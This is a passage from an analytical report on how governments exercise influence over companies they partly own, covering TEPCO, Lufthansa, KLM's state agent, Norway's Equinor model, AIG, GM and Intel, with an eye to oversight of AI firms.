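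The state was also behind schedule. Niigata had raised seven matters with the national government before accepting the restart. The progress report it received on 20 November 2026 showed that work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters and that none of the 88 road projects was complete, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026). The state-controlled company had started a reactor ten months earlier, before the state had finished the escape roads it promised.

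### An owner that needs the plant's profits

The state wants Kashiwazaki-Kariwa to run because the plant's profits help TEPCO pay for the accident and could raise the value of the fund's shares. Running the plant also supports the government's 2025 energy plan, which aims to raise nuclear power's share of Japan's energy from under 10% to around 20% by 2040, partly because data centres need more electricity. With these interests, the state may accept a risk that a neutral judge would not.

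A shareholder proposal, published by the investor network PRI, would have required TEPCO to build up a reserve of ¥23.4 trillion for a future accident at the plant and to charge its customers for it. The amount was the cost of the damage from Fukushima. Because the proposal would have changed the articles of incorporation, the fund had enough votes to block it alone. TEPCO may well have been unable to afford such a large reserve, but the fund also had a financial interest in the decision because it hoped to recover its money from the company.

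The argument for state control is that a company close to insolvency cannot spend heavily on safety. The plant now has a 15-metre seawall, several backup power sources and equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions. TEPCO earned nothing from nuclear power for nearly 14 years, and private creditors might not have waited that long. The argument is sound, but it supports giving TEPCO money more than giving the state seats on its board. Other Japanese utilities restarted 14 reactors before TEPCO restarted one, without a state fund taking over their boards. TEPCO needed the rescue because it had to pay for Fukushima, and they did not.

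The conflict of interest did not lead to a quick restart. Reactor 6 started almost 13 years after the date in the 2012 plan because TEPCO needed approval from the regulator and, in practice, the governor, and neither answered to TEPCO's board. If the fund's directors had been the only check on the restart, they would have had to decide whether to give up years of profit that their own business plan relied on.

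That pressure continues under a fifth plan, NDF and TEPCO's *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), which ministers approved on 26 January 2026, five days after the restart. The plan includes a section on how the state will recover its money. According to Japan IR's summary, TEPCO recorded a loss of ¥903 billion for removing melted fuel at Fukushima and aims to save another ¥3.1 trillion by the 2034 financial year. Under the 2012 agreement, TEPCO must consult the fund on its annual budget, so the fund could insist that cuts to spending on guards, alarms and inspections do not count towards the savings target.

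## Seats attached to pandemic rescues

The Japanese state meant to give up control of TEPCO within a few years but still held its shares more than a decade later. European governments that rescued airlines during the pandemic made firmer plans to end their involvement. A government that buys into a company in an emergency may take a temporary board seat to monitor its investment until it sells. Germany obtained two such seats at Lufthansa in 2020. The Netherlands supported KLM without taking a seat, but appointed a state agent who could attend and speak at board meetings but not vote.

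### The European rules of 2020

The European Union restricts state aid because public money can give a company an unfair advantage over its competitors. In May 2020 the European Commission, which enforces the restriction, began to let governments put capital into companies that the pandemic had harmed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *COVID-19 pressure points European Commission issues State aid rules for COVID-19* (2020), the Commission's conditions covered the state's entry, remuneration and exit, and the company's governance. This kind of aid was originally due to end on 1 July 2021 (Competition Policy International, 2020).

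Companies that took the capital faced limits on dividends and acquisitions, as DWF's *State aid law European Commission amends COVID-19 Temporary Framework* explains. EY's 2024 evaluation for the Dutch finance ministry, *Evaluatie Steunpakket KLM*, found that most airline rescues also restricted practices such as bonuses and aggressive marketing. Lufthansa had to give up take-off and landing slots in Frankfurt and Munich to competitors. These conditions applied whether or not a government had a seat on the company's board.

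Rising charges were another way to encourage companies to repay the state and end its involvement. The rate on most of Germany's capital in Lufthansa started at 4% a year and was set to rise to 9.5%.

Germany and France also had to appoint a monitoring trustee for their airlines, an outside firm that checked compliance with the conditions and reported to the Commission. Under the Commission's model terms, the company pays the trustee, but the Commission must approve the choice and can instruct the trustee. A trustee can also receive a shareholder's voting rights, though EY would allow that only in exceptional cases.

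### Lufthansa's two seats

Lufthansa and the German government agreed on a €9 billion rescue on 25 May 2020, according to CNN's *Lufthansa clinches $10 billion bailout from German government* (2020). Most of the money was to come from the Economic Stabilisation Fund, which Germany had set up to support companies during the pandemic. The fund would pay €300 million for new shares, giving it 20% of the company, and provide €5.7 billion as silent participations, a form of capital without ordinary voting rights. The state bank KfW and private banks would provide up to €3 billion in credit.

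The Loadstar's *Lufthansa to get €9bn bailout, but state wants 20% and seats* reported that the government got two seats on Lufthansa's supervisory board, although the chief executive, Carsten Spohr, had argued against any government control. According to Lufthansa Group's *Economic Stabilization Fund approves Lufthansa's stabilization package* (2020), the company would fill the seats in agreement with the government. One of the two members would join the audit committee, which oversees the accounts.

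That wording gave the government a say over the candidates without requiring them to be officials, let alone ministers like those on Volkswagen's board. However, an independent businessperson with no legal duty to report to the state would have to keep Lufthansa's secrets even from the finance ministry.

The fund promised not to exercise its voting rights on day-to-day matters, ch-aviation reported. If another company tried to take over Lufthansa, the fund could raise its stake to 25% plus one share, a blocking minority. If Lufthansa failed to pay what it owed on the silent participations, the fund could convert some of them into another 5% of the shares, but only from 2024, according to AirInsight.

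Germany's fund also promised to sell all its Lufthansa shares by the end of 2023, provided that the airline had repaid the silent participations and the fund could sell the shares for at least €2.56 each plus 12% interest a year. After two years, that minimum would be about €3.20.

The fund was buying shares at €2.56 when they traded at €8.97, so it could profit even if the price halved. Such a profit would come largely at the expense of the existing shareholders, whose holdings the cheap new shares diluted, and would be weak evidence that the two board members had protected the taxpayer. Denmark and Sweden fared worse with the airline SAS, to which they had also provided capital. SAS sought bankruptcy protection in 2022 and later expected its shareholders to receive nothing.

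Lufthansa's supervisory board accepted the package on 1 June. Its chairman, Karl-Ludwig Kley, called this "a very difficult decision" in Lufthansa Group's *Lufthansa Supervisory Board approves stabilization measures* (2020). The dividend ban and executive pay limits were conditions of the rescue, so they did not depend on how the state's two members voted.

On 10 May 2023, after a challenge by the airlines Ryanair and Condor, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's approval of the €6 billion in capital. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the decision of the Commission* (2023), the Commission was wrong to consider Lufthansa unable to obtain financing on the markets for all of its needs, and it failed to require a mechanism that would encourage Lufthansa to buy back Germany's shares as quickly as possible. EY adds that competitors could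 not take over the Lufthansa slots in practice, partly because they had to pay for them. The two board seats let the German state observe the company but did not correct these faults in the terms.

### A Dutch agent at KLM's board meetings

KLM belongs to Air France-KLM, in which both France and the Netherlands hold shares. France supported the group's French side with €7 billion in loans and guarantees in May 2020. In 2021 it converted its €3 billion loan into a form of capital and agreed to buy up to €1 billion of new shares, on conditions that kept this aid from reaching KLM. The Netherlands separately gave KLM a loan of up to €1 billion and guaranteed 90% of a €2.4 billion bank credit.

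During the financial crisis, the Dutch state nominated supervisory directors at several financial institutions, but they gave its interests only limited protection, especially when those interests conflicted with the company's. Dutch law requires such directors to serve the company. The government therefore created the new post of state agent for KLM and appointed Jeroen Kremers in autumn 2020. The Tweede Kamer's *Air France* (2021), a letter from two ministers to the lower house of parliament, stressed that he was not a board member and had no fiduciary duty to KLM, so he could concentrate entirely on whether the airline kept its promises.

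Kremers had stronger rights than most board observers. KLM had to send him the supervisory board's papers when the board members received them, as well as quarterly reports on the conditions. He could add items to the agenda and question the managers before a meeting. If he objected to a decision, he could raise it with the managers, then with the audit committee and the supervisory board. The matter could then go to the head of Air France-KLM, who would discuss it with the Dutch finance minister. KLM had to consult him about possible breaches but did not need his approval.

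Kremers wrote in his first report as state agent for KLM, *Eerste periodieke rapportage door de staatsagent over de implementatie en naleving* (2021), that he had attended every meeting of the supervisory board and its audit committee since his appointment. But KLM had not consulted him before buying a majority of Airtrade, a travel technology company, which it publicly called a strategic acquisition. The price was within a permitted limit. KLM agreed to tell him about such plans in future so that he could judge for himself whether they required consultation.

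### How KLM responded to his findings

The first report found that KLM had met its conditions so far. Relations worsened in November 2021, when Kremers concluded that KLM's cost figures did not match what it had promised. From then on, he hired aviation experts to check everything the airline gave him. His next report criticised KLM for letting pilots who lived in low-tax countries fly to work for free, which he saw as helping them avoid tax. Unions replied that his conduct was endangering the airline, according to Up in the Sky's *Kritiek op rapport over KLM hoort hier niet thuis* (2022).

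Kremers later wrote that KLM had cooperated until the conditions began to hurt. He said it stopped sending the quarterly reports for a time. KLM denied this and said it had met every deadline. They also disagreed about why he had stopped attending supervisory board meetings regularly in 2022. He said the chairman had repeatedly told him his presence made it harder for the board to supervise the managers. KLM said he had chosen to stay away, though he continued to receive the papers.

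In December 2022 Kremers sent the supervisory board a formal warning about costs. The board approved a budget for 2023 that, in his view, still broke KLM's promise. EY sets out his conclusions and the airline's replies, including these:

| Condition | Kremers' finding | KLM's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the costs it could influence by at least 15% | Met in 2021 and 2022, but €250 million short in 2023 and €475 million a year short from 2025 | It exceeded the target in 2020 to 2022, and the agreement did not contain the word "structural" |
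| Reduce staff pay and benefits until the aid ended | KLM abandoned the reductions in March 2022 | Inflation was high and staff were scarce |
| Pay executives no bonuses until the aid ended | KLM paid deferred 2019 bonuses too early | It acted on legal advice after a court ruling about a departing employee |
| Stop helping staff with possible tax avoidance | Not met | This was a difficult issue to settle with the unions |

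KLM's point about the missing word is weak, because its managers had confirmed to Kremers in November 2021 that the restructuring plan committed them to lasting savings. The airline had a better case on pay. The government had set the pay conditions without consulting the unions, and in March 2022 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, found that it should have consulted them. Germany, by contrast, had made union agreement to savings part of the Lufthansa rescue from the start.

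### Why the Dutch state did not enforce its terms

Kremers first told the government about possible breaches in 2021, when KLM still depended on the government's support. The Dutch government therefore had the information in time but did not use it effectively, whereas officials in the Post Office case had lacked crucial information for years. In June 2022 the finance minister complained to the chairman of KLM's supervisory board. The government considered enforcement action then but did not take it.

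KLM repaid its loans by mid-2022 and ended the package in April 2023, after which most of the conditions lapsed. The state did not seriously examine its legal options until then, and its lawyers rated the chances of success between nil and low. The agreement contained no fines and did not let the state demand early repayment if KLM broke its promises. EY understood that the banks had been unwilling or unable to accept such a clause because it could have endangered their own loans. The banks had a strong bargaining position, although the state's guarantee had cut the amount they stood to lose from €665 million to at most €240 million.

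Kremers thought the government had given up too easily. In the letter accompanying his final report, published under the name Staatsagent voor KLM (2023), he argued that the state could have gone to court or used its power as a large shareholder in Air France-KLM. He wrote that a government is not credible if it has only sanctions it cannot use. His argument is most convincing for the period before KLM repaid its loans, when the airline had much more to lose from a dispute. After that, even a willing government would have struggled to find an effective way to put pressure on KLM.

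The agent's position was also fragile. He relied on support from civil servants whose ministries had their own interests in the matter, and he felt that KLM was pressuring him over a draft of his last report. He finished it only after the finance ministry confirmed that it would cover him against claims by outsiders. EY recommends giving the job to an organisation in future, partly because disputes with a single agent easily become personal.

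### Which conditions held

The clearest success came before Kremers began attending KLM's board meetings. KLM could not draw most of the state's loan until the government had approved its restructuring plan. On 31 October 2020 ministers rejected the plan because the unions had not committed to lower pay for the full term of the package. Three days later, after the unions had signed, the government approved it. KLM later dropped the pay reductions, but withholding the money had brought quick agreement, which later warnings failed to do.

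Simple terms also worked better than ambitious ones. Anyone could check whether KLM had paid a dividend, and in May 2021 Kremers confirmed that it had not. Another clause entitled the state to an extra payment if KLM's debt fell far enough relative to its earnings within five years of the end of the aid. KLM paid €5.2 million under this clause in May 2024. Both sides had agreed to keep the clause in force after the package ended, along with a longer notice period for Air France-KLM's promises to keep KLM in the Netherlands.

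A state-appointed director might have made little difference to the broken promises. KLM's managers believed they needed to raise pay to cope with inflation and a staff shortage. A director who agreed would have had good reason to vote for the increase, because a director's duty was to KLM, not to the rescue agreement. At Lufthansa, too, the limits on dividends and executive pay came from the contract and the Commission's conditions. The two seats gave the state information and a chance to argue, which could help it notice a breach but could not replace a penalty for one.

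The rising cost of state money encouraged KLM to repay early, as intended, but early repayment also released the airline from most of its obligations. Some of its environmental targets ran to 2030, although the package was due to end by 2026. A government that rescued a reactor builder or an AI company in return for safety promises could lose those promises in the same way, just as the company became strong enough to ignore the government.

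EY suggests penalizing companies that break their terms with fines, higher interest or suspended payments, and including clauses that expressly survive repayment. It also advises governments to keep rescue conditions mainly financial and pursue other public goals through legislation, which a company cannot escape by repaying a loan.

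## Ownership exercised through the shareholders' meeting

At KLM, the Dutch government used an agent without a vote because it doubted that a state-appointed director could protect its interests. Norway's general policy is to keep government representatives off company boards, although the state is a very large shareholder. In 2022 it had stakes in 70 companies, managed by 12 ministries, according to the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *New report to the Storting on state ownership* (2022). The stakes were worth NOK 1,179 billion at the end of 2021. The state helps to choose the directors and votes at the general meeting, but leaves the directors to run the company.

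### Who may sit on the board

The Norwegian Government's *How state ownership is exercised*, part of a 2022 white paper, sets out rules on who may serve on company boards. Civil servants cannot join a company's board if their ministry or agency regularly handles matters of material importance to the company or its industry. This is meant to prevent bias and protect public trust in official decisions. Ministers and their political staff generally may not hold any directorships. Members of parliament should stay off the boards of companies that parliament oversees, unless they are unlikely to stand for re-election.

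The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) is less strict. Civil servants may serve on boards if the state chooses them on merit and they follow rules on conflicts of interest. Politicians who can materially influence a company's operating conditions should not serve, and the commentary extends this to ministers, heads of regulatory agencies and their deputies. This would exclude Lower Saxony's premier from Volkswagen's board, but the guidelines are not binding and are written for companies that the state controls.

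Sweden is closer to the OECD's position than to Norway's. Its ministers stay off the boards of state companies, but ministry officials sit on some boards alongside people from business. Under Swedish policy, the chair should also consult the government before especially important decisions, which can give it early warning even where no official is on the board.

### Does Norway hold seats at Equinor?

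The Norwegian state owns about two thirds of the oil and gas company Equinor. In 2026, Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed that the public appoint or elect a majority of the directors at leading AI companies. His campaign's plan, *First, Do No Harm*, cited as a precedent that "Norway holds board seats in Equinor".

*How state ownership is exercised*, from Norway's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, states, "The State is not represented on the boards." Equinor's shareholders do not elect the directors directly. Under Norwegian law, a large company normally has a corporate assembly, which elects the board. The general meeting elects two thirds of the assembly's members, and the employees elect the rest.

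In June 2026 Equinor announced that its nomination committee had recommended Jarle Roth as chair, along with six other directors (Equinor, 2026). The assembly elected all seven a week later, according to chemXplore's *Equinor ASA elects Jarle Roth as board chair* (2026). The board also has employee representatives. The assembly had elected or re-elected three of them the year before, according to AGCC's *Election to Equinor's board of directors* (2025).

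Some of the directors used to work for the state, but their earlier jobs do not make them representatives of a ministry. Haakon Bruun-Hanssen, whom the committee first proposed in 2022, headed the armed forces until 2020 (Equinor, 2022). Roth once ran Eksportkreditt Norge, which arranged state loans for exporters (Equinor, 2025).

The campaign could fairly have said that Norway has great influence over who sits on Equinor's board. As majority shareholder, the state can largely decide whom the general meeting elects to the assembly, where those members outnumber the employees' representatives two to one. But this is a poor precedent for publicly appointed directors, because Norway designed its system to avoid having them.

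### Choosing directors and telling them what the state wants

In many partly state-owned companies, the general meeting elects a nomination committee to propose candidates for the board. The state normally asks for one committee member to be an employee of the ministry that manages its shares. This official helps to select directors but takes no part in the board's decisions, and is supposed to consider the interests of all shareholders. In a company it owns outright, the state chooses the directors itself and interviews them every year.

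Directors usually serve for up to two years, but the government assesses each of them annually and can seek to replace them before their terms end. This gives directors a reason to follow the state's wishes even between elections.

Once in each parliamentary term, the Norwegian government presents a white paper to the Storting, the country's parliament, setting out what it expects from state-backed companies on subjects such as returns, climate, executive pay and openness. Each board decides how to meet these expectations. Parliament can tell the government how to use its shares, but its resolutions bind a company only if the general meeting adopts them or parliament passes a law.

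Between general meetings, officials usually meet each company every quarter. They can ask questions and criticise plans, but the Norwegian ministry describes what they say as input, not instructions. A chair may find this distinction hard to maintain when the questions come from an employee of the largest shareholder. In Britain, a board that regularly treated such questions as instructions could make the government a shadow director.

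The state can have the reasons for its vote recorded in the minutes, even if it supports the board's proposal. Other shareholders and the public can then see what the state wanted. A state-appointed director's arguments in a confidential board meeting leave no public record.

### What the general meeting can decide

Under Norwegian company law, a minister has authority as owner only in the general meeting. The meeting approves the accounts and dividends, chooses the auditor and, in companies without a corporate assembly, elects the board. It also decides on mergers and on changes to the share capital and the articles of association.

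According to the Norwegian Government, a shareholder with more than a third of the votes and capital can block a change to the articles or a merger. A shareholder with more than half controls elections and the accounts, and one with two thirds also controls the articles and mergers. A shareholder with nine tenths can force the others to sell their shares.

The shareholders' meeting generally cannot approve a higher dividend than the board proposes, even if one shareholder owns two thirds of the company. This limit does not apply if the state owns the whole company.

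Shareholders' powers differ between countries, so a government that wants to copy Norway has to check the law where the company is registered. The table shows the usual rules, which a company's articles can sometimes change.

| Decision | Norway | Britain | Germany | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elect a director | Over half of votes cast, or election by the corporate assembly | Over half of votes cast | Over half of votes cast, for shareholders' seats on the supervisory board | The candidates with the most votes win |
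| Remove an elected director | The body that elected the director decides | Over half of votes cast | Three quarters of votes cast | Over half of all voting shares |
| Change the articles | Two thirds of votes cast and of capital represented | Three quarters of votes cast | Three quarters of capital represented | Over half of all voting shares, after the board proposes the change |
| Instruct the board | Yes, within the law and the articles | Three quarters of votes cast | Only if managers ask the meeting to decide | No general power |

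Delaware law lets the board veto changes to a company's articles (called the certificate of incorporation in the US). A government with 60% of the shares could not add a safety rule to that document without the board's approval. It would first have to replace a majority of the directors. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can normally remove them early only for cause, such as serious misconduct. With a third of the seats up for election each year, replacing a majority takes two annual meetings.

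Removing a director of a British company usually takes several weeks. Under the Companies Act, holders of 5% of the voting shares can require the board to call a meeting. The board has 21 days to call it and can schedule it up to 28 days later, so directors can delay the vote for up to seven weeks. The company must also receive at least 28 days' notice of a proposal to remove a director. In Germany, shareholders' meetings require at least 30 days' notice, but the three-quarters threshold for removal is often the greater obstacle.

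In Delaware, how long it takes to remove directors depends heavily on the company's own rules. Shareholders can call a special meeting only if the certificate of incorporation or by-laws allow it. But unless the certificate forbids it, holders of a majority of the shares can remove directors by written consent, without a meeting. If the board isn't staggered, a majority owner can do this in a day.

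A Norwegian corporate assembly can also act quickly. Equinor's nomination committee first recommended Roth as a director on 19 November 2025. The assembly elected him on 26 November, and he joined the board on 1 December (Equinor, 2025). Nobody opposed the owner, so a disputed removal could well take longer.

### When a minister wants a different decision

Norwegian law gives the government one direct way to overturn a business decision. In limited companies that the state owns outright, the government can review decisions about very large investments, or about reorganisations that greatly affect the workforce, if important social considerations justify it. According to a 2017 legal study that the Norwegian Government cites, no government had used this power.

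That is good evidence that ministers are reluctant to overrule boards openly. It does not show that boards always get their way, because directors who expect a minister to object may change a plan in advance.

In a company with other shareholders, the minister has to act through the general meeting. Suppose the state owns 67% of a listed Norwegian energy company whose board has approved a new gas plant. The minister thinks the design is unsafe and wants the company to stop the project. The chair listens to the ministry's concerns, but the board decides to continue.

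The state can then demand an extraordinary general meeting and propose an instruction to cancel the plant, which it has enough votes to pass. But the board must not follow an instruction that breaks the law, treats shareholders unequally or harms their common interests. If cancelling the plant costs the company NOK 3 billion, the other shareholders bear about NOK 1 billion of the loss. They could object that the state was pursuing its own policy at their expense. The minister would have a stronger case with evidence that an accident was likely and would cost the company more than cancellation.

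The government is cautious about instructing the board through the shareholders' meeting, even when this is lawful. Such instructions blur who is responsible for the result and could make the state liable. Directors may take an instruction as a sign that the owner no longer trusts them, and resign. The minister may also have to answer to parliament for a decision that the board would normally make.

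The state could instead replace the board, but the new directors would owe the same loyalty to the company and might reach the same conclusion about the plant. The state could also use its two-thirds majority to amend the articles to ban such plants.

Under Norway's own policy, ministries should use instruments other than ownership for aims outside the state's goal as an owner, which suggests regulation for a safety problem like this. A regulator can apply the same rule to a private competitor, while an instruction from the general meeting affects only one company.

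### What the state gains and loses by staying out

Keeping officials off the board makes it clearer who is responsible. If a project fails, the directors cannot say that the ministry's representative voted for it, and the minister can judge them without defending a colleague. UKGI, which puts its own staff on British boards, has to manage that conflict of interest for each director. The separation is unusual. Most of the nine governments that answered an OECD survey in 2017 did not clearly separate the board's role from the owner's. In Egypt, it was not uncommon for state holding companies to intervene in their subsidiaries' day-to-day decisions.

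Norway's separation of the state's roles as owner and regulator reduces conflicts between them but does not remove them. A central unit manages most of the state's shares in companies whose main purpose is to earn a return. For companies with public policy goals, the ministry responsible for the industry usually manages the shares and may also set the industry's rules. The government advises these ministries to divide the work between departments and tell the company which role they are acting in. The treasury still receives the dividends. An owner that needs a company's profits, as the Japanese state does at TEPCO, has a reason to tolerate risk whether or not its officials attend board meetings.

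The main drawback is that the state has limited access to information. In a partly owned company, the Norwegian state normally receives no more information than other shareholders and cannot demand more. The board may tell large owners something in confidence if it has a good reason, such as needing their votes for a merger. A ministry that relies on quarterly meetings may learn of a failed safety test nearly three months after it happens.

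How much a board seat would improve on this depends on what information the board receives. Lower Saxony had seats on Volkswagen's board but got no warning from them of the fraud there, while Tom Cooper's seat on the Post Office board helped him get the company's legal advice. A Norwegian ministry could not have demanded such advice from a company it only partly owned.

The evidence on performance is inconclusive. OECD's *Boards of Directors of State-Owned Enterprises*, an overview of more than 30 economies, concludes that efforts to professionalise boards and shield them from political intervention have generally worked. But governments usually made several such changes together, so the effect of removing officials is hard to isolate. The OECD also warns that managers can more easily serve their own interests when the owner is too passive or distant. Norway tries to avoid this with annual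 assessments and frequent meetings, which require skilled officials even though none sits on a board.

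## Stakes without seats, from the 2008 rescues to Intel

Norway keeps its officials off company boards but uses its votes to choose directors. The United States has sometimes promised to do even less with companies in which it owns shares. After the 2008 financial crisis, it gave independent trustees control of its majority stake in the insurer AIG and largely let General Motors' managers run the company. In 2025 it took almost a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote, with few exceptions, as Intel's board recommends. These promises limit a government only as a shareholder, not as a regulator, lender or customer.

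### The trust that held AIG

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, gave AIG an emergency loan to prevent its disorderly collapse. In return, AIG had to give up about 77.9% of its equity. According to the New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions*, the stake went into a trust for the benefit of the Treasury, and therefore taxpayers. The trust was meant to avoid the conflicts that control of the world's largest insurer could create for the government or the New York Fed, especially with the central bank's supervision and monetary policy.

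After consulting the Treasury, the New York Fed chose three trustees with experience of leading large companies for the AIG Credit Facility Trust. The trustees controlled all the votes attached to its shares, including votes to elect directors, and had to use them in taxpayers' interests and to maximise the value of the shares. The New York Fed had no say in how they voted, but they needed its approval to sell the shares. The trustees said the trust's terms left daily management of AIG to the company's executives and board.

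This arrangement kept the votes away from officials who had other powers over AIG, but it did not make AIG independent of those officials. The New York Fed was still its lender, and the trustees acknowledged that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury were involved in matters including its restructuring, pay and risk controls. The trustees also had to maximise the value of the shares, so they would have had little basis for asking AIG to give up profits for other public aims.

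### General Motors and the ignition switch

The government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors (GM) for a stake of roughly 60%, and lost about $10 billion when it sold, Fortune (2025) reported. The Treasury sent observers to struggling banks after the crisis, but at GM it largely kept out of daily business. It wanted to stabilise the company and leave. It sold its last GM shares around 2013, about a year after it left AIG, according to Patterson and Mallaby's podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Romero (2013), in *Treasury's Role in the Decision for GM To Provide Pension Payments*, examined how far the Treasury had been involved when GM topped up the pensions of some workers at Delphi, a parts maker.

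While the government owned shares in GM, people at the company knew about a faulty ignition switch that could make cars stall. GM took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million cars, and it linked the switches to at least 13 deaths, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. The first recall came in February 2014, soon after the government had sold the last of its shares.

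GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long to address fatal flaws in its ignition switches. His investigators interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. He found that one committee after another had reviewed the problem and either done nothing or acted too slowly. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that GM's top officials, including chief executive Mary Barra, had known few details.

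The directors seem to have been no better informed. *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle* (Huddleston, 2014) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on an anonymous source, that they never received the internal reports on the switches. According to Deadline Detroit's summary of a New York Times investigation, they rarely discussed vehicle safety beyond periodic reviews of product quality and treated even the first recall as routine. If these reports are right, the Treasury could not have learned of the fault from the board. A Treasury official with a seat would probably have missed it too, as Lower Saxony's ministers missed the fraud at Volkswagen.

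Valukas chaired a law firm that worked for GM, so he was not a neutral investigator. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, told him that his report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges. It accused him of leaving out evidence that GM's most senior managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect. It also argued that GM's early-warning reports to the federal safety regulator had revealed deaths and injuries from the switch as early as 2004. If so, the government had clues to the fault years before it owned any of GM. Using those clues better would probably have protected drivers more than putting a Treasury director on a board that seldom discussed safety.

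### What Intel and the government agreed

Intel had won large grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, but had received only $2.2 billion by 2025. On 22 August 2025 it agreed to give the Commerce Department shares in exchange for the remaining money. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, sets out the terms.

The government would pay Intel $8.87 billion and receive up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average price of $20.47. The $5.7 billion in accelerated grants accounted for 274.6 million of the shares. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released as Intel received $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a military chip programme. If Intel never receives some of that money, the government still gets half of the shares left in escrow and the other half are cancelled.

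Intel called the stake "passive ownership", with no seat on the board and no other governance or information rights. The week of the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that the government's shares would not carry votes, according to Fortune. In the final agreement they do, but the department must vote for the board's candidates and for any proposal the board recommends, and against all others. It does not have to break the law to do so, and it can vote freely on anything that would:

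- breach the share agreement or the warrants that came with it;
- end Intel's relationship with the government or seriously harm it;
- seriously harm Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrants.

The exception for Intel's relationship with the government could matter most. It would probably cover a vote on whether to leave a military programme, for example.

Outside these exceptions, the promise strengthens Intel's board against the other shareholders. If every shareholder votes, a proposal that the board opposes needs about 55.5% of the other shareholders' votes to get a majority. Intel warned investors that the arrangement would reduce their influence over who sits on the board. The promise could also work against safety. If shareholders asked Intel to delay a chip with a security flaw and the board objected, the government would have to vote against the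 delay unless an exception applied.

The warrants give the government more targeted influence. They let it buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. Intel's shares closed at $62.54 on 1 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). At that price, the government would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth about $15 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel's board can still sell the foundry business without the government's consent, but the warrants make a sale much more expensive.

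In becoming a large shareholder, the government also gave up some of the rights it had as a funder. The deal released Intel from most of its obligations under the grants. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reports that the deal also removed the recovery and profit-sharing terms that applied to the $2.2 billion Intel had already received.

### From one chipmaker to 41 companies

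Intel was the largest of many such deals. In mid-2026 *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, a Council on Foreign Relations tracker, listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion. In July the Commerce Department planned to require shares from seven more companies in return for technology funding (Nitzberg 2026, *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies as a condition*). The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes these stakes, reported that by late 2026 the government had acquired stakes in 41 companies or announced deals to do so, 27 of them through the Commerce Department (*The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*). OpenAI has also offered the government a stake.

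The terms vary widely. These examples come from CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* and S&P Global's *US government expands stakes in metals companies*.

| Company | What the government received | What the company received |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares, and warrants | Grants it had already won |
| MP Materials, a rare-earth producer | Preferred shares and a ten-year warrant, for a stake of about 15% | $400 million |
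| Lithium Americas | Warrants for 5% | Later loan payments |
| Trilogy Metals | 10% | $35.6 million |
| US Steel | A "golden share" with a veto over some decisions | Permission for its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel |

The government's influence at MP Materials extends beyond its shares. According to CFR, the 2025 deal combines equity and debt with an agreement to buy the company's output.

The government's position in US Steel is nearly the opposite of its position in Intel. The Cato Institute says the golden share in US Steel gives the government control over business decisions without a direct financial stake. The golden share is a form of consent right, so on the decisions it covers, that one share gives the government more power than its 433 million ordinary shares in Intel do.

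### Influence through other powers

The government used pressure to get its Intel stake. On 7 August 2025, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Tan then went to the White House, where Trump later said he had suggested that Intel give the government 10% of the company. On 18 August, a Commerce Department official, David Shapiro, called Intel's finance chief. According to board minutes cited in a shareholder's lawsuit, Shapiro warned Intel not to make "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation".

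The board could refuse, but Shapiro said he could not predict the consequences and advised it to consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. The Los Angeles Times reports that two days later the directors wanted to renegotiate the terms on how the government would vote, but they eventually accepted them.

The shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in April 2026 (Justia, *Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026) and calls the deal extortion. Intel and the Commerce Department say it was legal. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reported that a judge would hear the case on 10 December. The minutes are Intel's own record of the call, but Intel wrote them before anyone had sued.

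Officials have also tried to find Intel customers. Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel for their chips, according to Patterson and Mallaby, who cite the New York Times. The Cato Institute notes that Cook was seeking relief from tariffs when the administration reportedly pressured him. Trump later announced a deal between Apple and Intel, which surprised Intel's own executives, according to Semafor's *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal*. The two companies had already been talking for months, so they may have had commercial reasons for a deal. But the government was openly using its position to help a company it partly owned, and Intel's competitors could not expect the same help.

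The government has put similar pressure on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, without owning any of it. In November 2026, Nvidia's board forced out its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board rejected his offer to return, then reinstated him within days. Nvidia said the board had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that Huang's return posed no security risk. Vice President JD Vance had also lobbied the directors. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

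Trump had a reason to exaggerate his role, and the directors may have changed their minds partly because investors and employees wanted Huang back. Even so, the government influenced who would run the company without owning shares or holding a board seat. A state-appointed director would have had one vote on that decision.

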